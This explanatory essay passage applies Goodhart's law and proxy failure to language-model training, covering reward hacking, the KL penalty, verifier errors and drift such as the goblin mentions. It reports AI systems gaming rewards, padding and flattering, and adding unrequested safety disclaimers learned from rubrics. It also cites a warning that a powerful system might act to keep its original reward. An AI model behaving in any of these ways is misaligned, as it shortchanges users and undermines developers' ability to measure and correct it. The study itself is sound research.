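In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue that a single mechanism causes such failures in economics, biology and AI. They describe every case as a regulator pursuing a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats and paid residents for each rat's tail. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city, and some residents bred rats to collect the payment.

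According to the theory, pressure tends to separate a proxy from its goal when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are ways to raise it that do little or nothing for the goal. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, so the newborns race for a place. Strong forearms help in the race, so a weak infant that has put its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one.

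AI training meets both conditions, because scores change the model and a model can raise its score in many ways without improving its answers. But John and colleagues claim only that there is pressure toward failure, and that whether failure occurs depends on what limits that pressure. For example, a company may go bankrupt if its internal targets drift too far from profit, which limits the drift. The forces that drive or limit drift in a model are mostly different.

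### Motive

Officers in Vietnam inflated body counts to keep their posts, and auditors document their work partly to protect themselves in court. A model has no career or legal liability, so these causes of drift are absent. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield point out that employers must pay human workers to set aside their own aims, whereas designers give an AI system its goal. A conflict still arises if the reward differs from what the designers want. OpenAI once trained a system to earn points in a boat-racing video game, and it circled around the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

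The lack of motives also makes gaming more likely in trained models than among people. Most Chicago teachers apparently did not alter their pupils' answers, even under pressure. But training reinforces a high-scoring answer whether or not it is honest, so once a model produces a trick that works, neither conscience nor fear of discovery stops the trick from becoming more common.

A model can also learn a defensive style from its reward. In the medical rubric training by Mahmoud and colleagues, safety disclaimers increased more than any other kind of content. If rubric writers worry about liability, a model trained on their rubric can learn to write as if it had the same worry.

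### Restraint and the KL penalty

Suppose someone hires a worker to move boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The worker walks around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that law and custom add implied terms to every contract, and that a worker who ignores them risks paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward.

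Language models have since learned a great deal about human norms from text and can often tell what a user means by a vague request, but a reward is not a request for them to interpret. In a commentary on John and colleagues, Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers describe a child who is told to put a tablet down and understands what the parent means, but places it on the table and keeps watching. They note that most machines do not work out the purpose behind a reward formula, so a reminder that might shame the child would not affect them.

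A model's main restraint is the set of habits it acquired in earlier training, and developers often add a penalty for moving away from them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which in words is:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is usually a copy saved before training by reward began. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it. KL is the average of log(p/q) over the answers the trained model writes, where p is an answer's probability under the trained model and q is its probability under the reference model. It is zero if the two models are identical, and an answer whose probability has risen from 1% to 60% contributes log 60, or about 4.1. The weight β sets the penalty for each unit of KL.

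If training reaches the best possible result for this objective, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). Suppose that ordinary answers earn 0.5, and that padded answers earn 1.0 because the verifier overrates them:

| Penalty weight β | Padded answers after training, if 1 in 100 before | Padded answers after training, if 1 in a million before |
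|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 2.2% |

The KL penalty is good at keeping a very rare trick rare, but a trick the model already uses now and then can take over. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026; RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) explains that the penalty limits how much a model changes but not the direction of the change. Unlike a doctor's sense of duty, which favours the patient, the penalty favours whatever the model did before. If the answers that earned 1.0 had contained frank and useful advice, the penalty would have held them back just as firmly.

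Experiments confirm that the penalty is unreliable protection. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training a small model on a weak judge's scores with no penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already reducing the model's use of a trick. A strong penalty pulled the model back toward its original mix of answers, which cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

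The result also depends on the route training takes. Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current one. In theory, training in four such stages should have the same result as a single stage with a quarter of the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that these resets led to a significantly higher true reward than a single stage did, which the theory does not explain.

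The penalty makes drift less likely when the original model was already good and training does not need to change it much. In other cases, professional norms probably protect unmeasured work better than the penalty does.

### Effort and answer length

Tasks compete in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model partly because workers have limited time and energy. A language model doesn't tire, and it can add a paragraph of advice without removing a citation. Chicago teachers cut back on science and social studies, but the factuality training by Chen, Asai and colleagues barely affected a language model's mathematics and programming. Training is therefore less likely than a school target to damage whole subjects. However, a small model has limited capacity and may lose one skill as it learns another.

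Qualities can still compete within an answer. A developer may limit its length, and even without a limit, a reader may miss an urgent warning in the middle of a very long answer. Some trade-offs are also inherent in the task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car, where speed is easy to reward and cooperation with other drivers is hard to reward. Even though the car never tires, it can't both go first and let another driver in. They suggest that designers may need to reward speed less than they could, so that weaker and less reliable rewards for cooperation still have an effect.

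Fatigue also limits how far a bonus can push a worker, and the KL penalty similarly limits how far a reward can push a model in training. In the example above, only the ratio of reward to β matters, so halving the penalty has the same effect as doubling the reward. With no penalty, even a tiny advantage in reward would eventually shift all the probability to the highest-scoring answers. Blanken and Lepore predict the same of soldiers who have fixed resources and no other reason to care about the outcome. The prediction that harm grows with the strength of the reward should therefore apply best to models trained with a substantial penalty. Without one, a weak reward may do the same harm as a strong one, only more slowly.

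### Pressure

Training can find flaws in a check that people would almost never come across by accident. Suppose a flaw shows up in one answer in 10,000. An official who writes 100 reports a year would come across it about once a century. A training run that scores eight answers to each of 500 questions at every step would produce an example every two or three steps, and would then make similar answers more likely.

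A trick that works on one question can also spread to others, because the same model answers them all. *Wrong the Same Way* compares a shared model with a separate model for each question. Depending on the setting, the trick made up between 5% and 100% of the shared model's answers, and that model's accuracy ranged from 93% down to zero. In the separate models, the trick's share of answers always stayed below its original level.

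People do not have to search at random, however. Mihnea Moldoveanu, in another commentary on John and colleagues, imagines a salesperson with $4 million of sales to close in a year. The commission is 10% on the first million in each quarter, 15% on the second and 20% on anything more. Spreading the sales evenly over the year earns $400,000, and closing them all in one quarter earns $650,000. People are good at finding loopholes like this, which anyone can foresee by reading the pay plan carefully, whereas training is good at finding ones that nobody foresaw.

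The quality of the reward affects how long a developer can usefully keep training a model on it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a language model was trained on a reward model's scores. The language model's true performance rose and then fell, but this pattern was milder when the reward model was larger and had learned from more data. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, note that the field has moved from reward models based on human preferences to verifiable rewards, which allow much longer training. Longer training is an advantage if the check covers what people want, but when an accurate check is incomplete, the model's neglect of whatever the check omits has more time to grow.

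In training, the pressure to score well can also stop by itself. If every answer in a group passes, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from that group. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that this happened within a few steps when rewards were based only on the outcome. By contrast, a hospital that has passed every inspection still has to prepare for the next one.

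Together, these differences make gaming more likely in training than in most institutions, especially where the verifier makes rare but large errors. They make neglect more likely only if the reward keeps scoring some answers higher than others after further gains have stopped being useful.

### Repair

An AI developer can train copies of the same model under two different rewards and compare the results. Chen and colleagues did this and found that adding a judgement of relevance repaired most of the harm from rewarding precision alone. A ministry can't send the same children through school twice under different rules, so researchers have to rely on comparisons between groups, such as Dee and Jacob's comparison of states.

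Some AI experiments can compare a flawed reward with an exact one, which schools and hospitals can't do because they have no exact measure of their goals. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, small models had to explain the decisions of rules written as computer code, so the researchers could score every explanation exactly. They also defined seven flawed verifiers. In every repeated run, training on one overly generous verifier led to a lower true score than training on the exact reward.

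A developer can sometimes correct a model's bad habits during training instead of starting again. Baldo and colleagues propose having a language model read samples of the output during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. They tested this method on clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained on the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising, but results on outside tests eventually fell. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and produced better final results.

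Institutions also have to persuade people to accept new rules. Contracts often leave terms open so that the parties can renegotiate later, and a worker who gains from the old terms may demand payment to give them up. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to designers who plan to revise an AI system's reward as they learn more. Current systems do not bargain over their rewards, but the two researchers warn that a more powerful one might act to keep its original reward.

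A developer can still correct a reward too late to keep its effects out of the next model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes models that had begun to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. The company traced this to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, although it had also spread to answers without that personality. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 had started training, and goblins became more common again in that model. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but if a reward gradually made a model less frank, its developer might not notice until someone thought to measure frankness.

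Easy reruns make lasting drift less likely, then, but only for qualities that someone outside the reward is checking.

### The laboratory and the model

Two of the precedents are mainly about the people who choose what to measure. Yankelovich's last two steps describe managers who dismiss what is hard to measure, and critics of evidence hierarchies object to how researchers choose their questions. A model in training doesn't choose its questions or its reward. The laboratory's staff are the nearest equivalent of the manager or the research funder, because they decide which tasks to train on and which benchmarks to report.

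Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also attribute faulty rewards mostly to designers, who may fail to foresee a situation, decide that covering it would take too many resources, lack a method for rewarding what they want, or plan to deal with it later. Higgins and colleagues, also commenting on John and colleagues, describe similar "proxy pruning" among psychologists, who often drop difficult questions about whether a test measures the right thing and keep the scores that are easy to report. This happens before anyone is rewarded for a high score.

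The move to verifiable rewards could be an example, since laboratories may be putting more work into mathematics and code partly because those tasks are easy to check, much as a funder might prefer questions suited to trials. But laboratories have also developed rubrics, claim checkers and relevance judges for questions without a single right answer, which they probably wouldn't have done if they thought unmeasured qualities were unimportant. This fits Yankelovich's first two steps better than the last two.

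The surrogation experiments with managers suggest a more direct test. Researchers could ask laboratory staff to choose between a model with better benchmark scores and one that serves users better, when the choice does not affect their pay or reputation. They could also compare how a laboratory divides its computing power among tasks before and after an exact check becomes available for one of them.

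The remedy depends on whether the model or the laboratory has drifted. If a reward has made a model's advice worse, the developer can change the reward and train again. But changing the reward for mathematics won't help if the laboratory never trains or tests its models on family advice. The two problems can also overlap, because developers now use language models to write rubrics. Whatever its beliefs, if it has any, a model that fills a rubric with easily listed items makes the kind of choice that Yankelovich criticised in managers.

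### Arguments against a single mechanism

The case for a common mechanism is strongest for gaming. Residents of Hanoi, marsupial infants and trained models can all raise a proxy in ways that do not serve the goal. They have very different motives or none, so motive cannot be essential to gaming.

Several of the published commentaries question whether the idea explains much more than this. Peter Nonacs argues that some of the biological examples are not failures. A peahen that chooses a mate for his large tail may have less healthy sons, but if they inherit the tail and attract more mates, she will have more grandchildren. Tuomas Pernu argues more generally that a failure for one system can be a success for another. Both objections have some force for AI as well, because a flattering answer may serve the company that wants satisfied users while failing the user who needed criticism. Whether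 a proxy has failed therefore depends on whose goal it was meant to serve.

More seriously, the general theory does not predict how much harm to expect. John and colleagues acknowledge that existing mathematical models are specific to their fields, and say they do not know what a unified model would look like. They also do not rigorously test their suggestion that failure is more likely in more complex systems. Without such predictions, the theory fits either outcome, since pressure can explain a proxy's failure and some constraint on that pressure can explain its success.

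More specific models do make predictions, and some are encouraging. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when very large errors in the reward are rare enough, loosening the KL penalty can make the best policies arbitrarily useful. When large errors are more common, some policies can earn enormous rewards while being no more useful than the original model. Large errors appeared to be rare enough in the reward models they tested, though they warn that this may not hold for future rewards. An imperfect proxy therefore doesn't have to fail under strong optimization, even in theory. Neglect of unmeasured qualities also requires that they compete with the measured ones, a condition the general theory leaves out.

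Kapeller and colleagues object that many proxies are bad from the start. Scientific publishers earn profit margins of 20 to 40% partly because researchers write and review papers for them without pay, so profit is a poor measure of how well a publisher serves science, even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. In reply, John and colleagues distinguish "open" failure, in which the proxy was always poor, from "closed" failure, in which pursuing the proxy makes it worse.

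DeepMind's GopherCite could not quote a source for some true statements because nobody had written one, and this would have been a problem however much the model was trained. By contrast, a claim checker that works well on ordinary answers can become misleading when training fills answers with padding. Weakening the reward or stopping training earlier should help with the padding, but the developer would need a different check for true statements that have no source.
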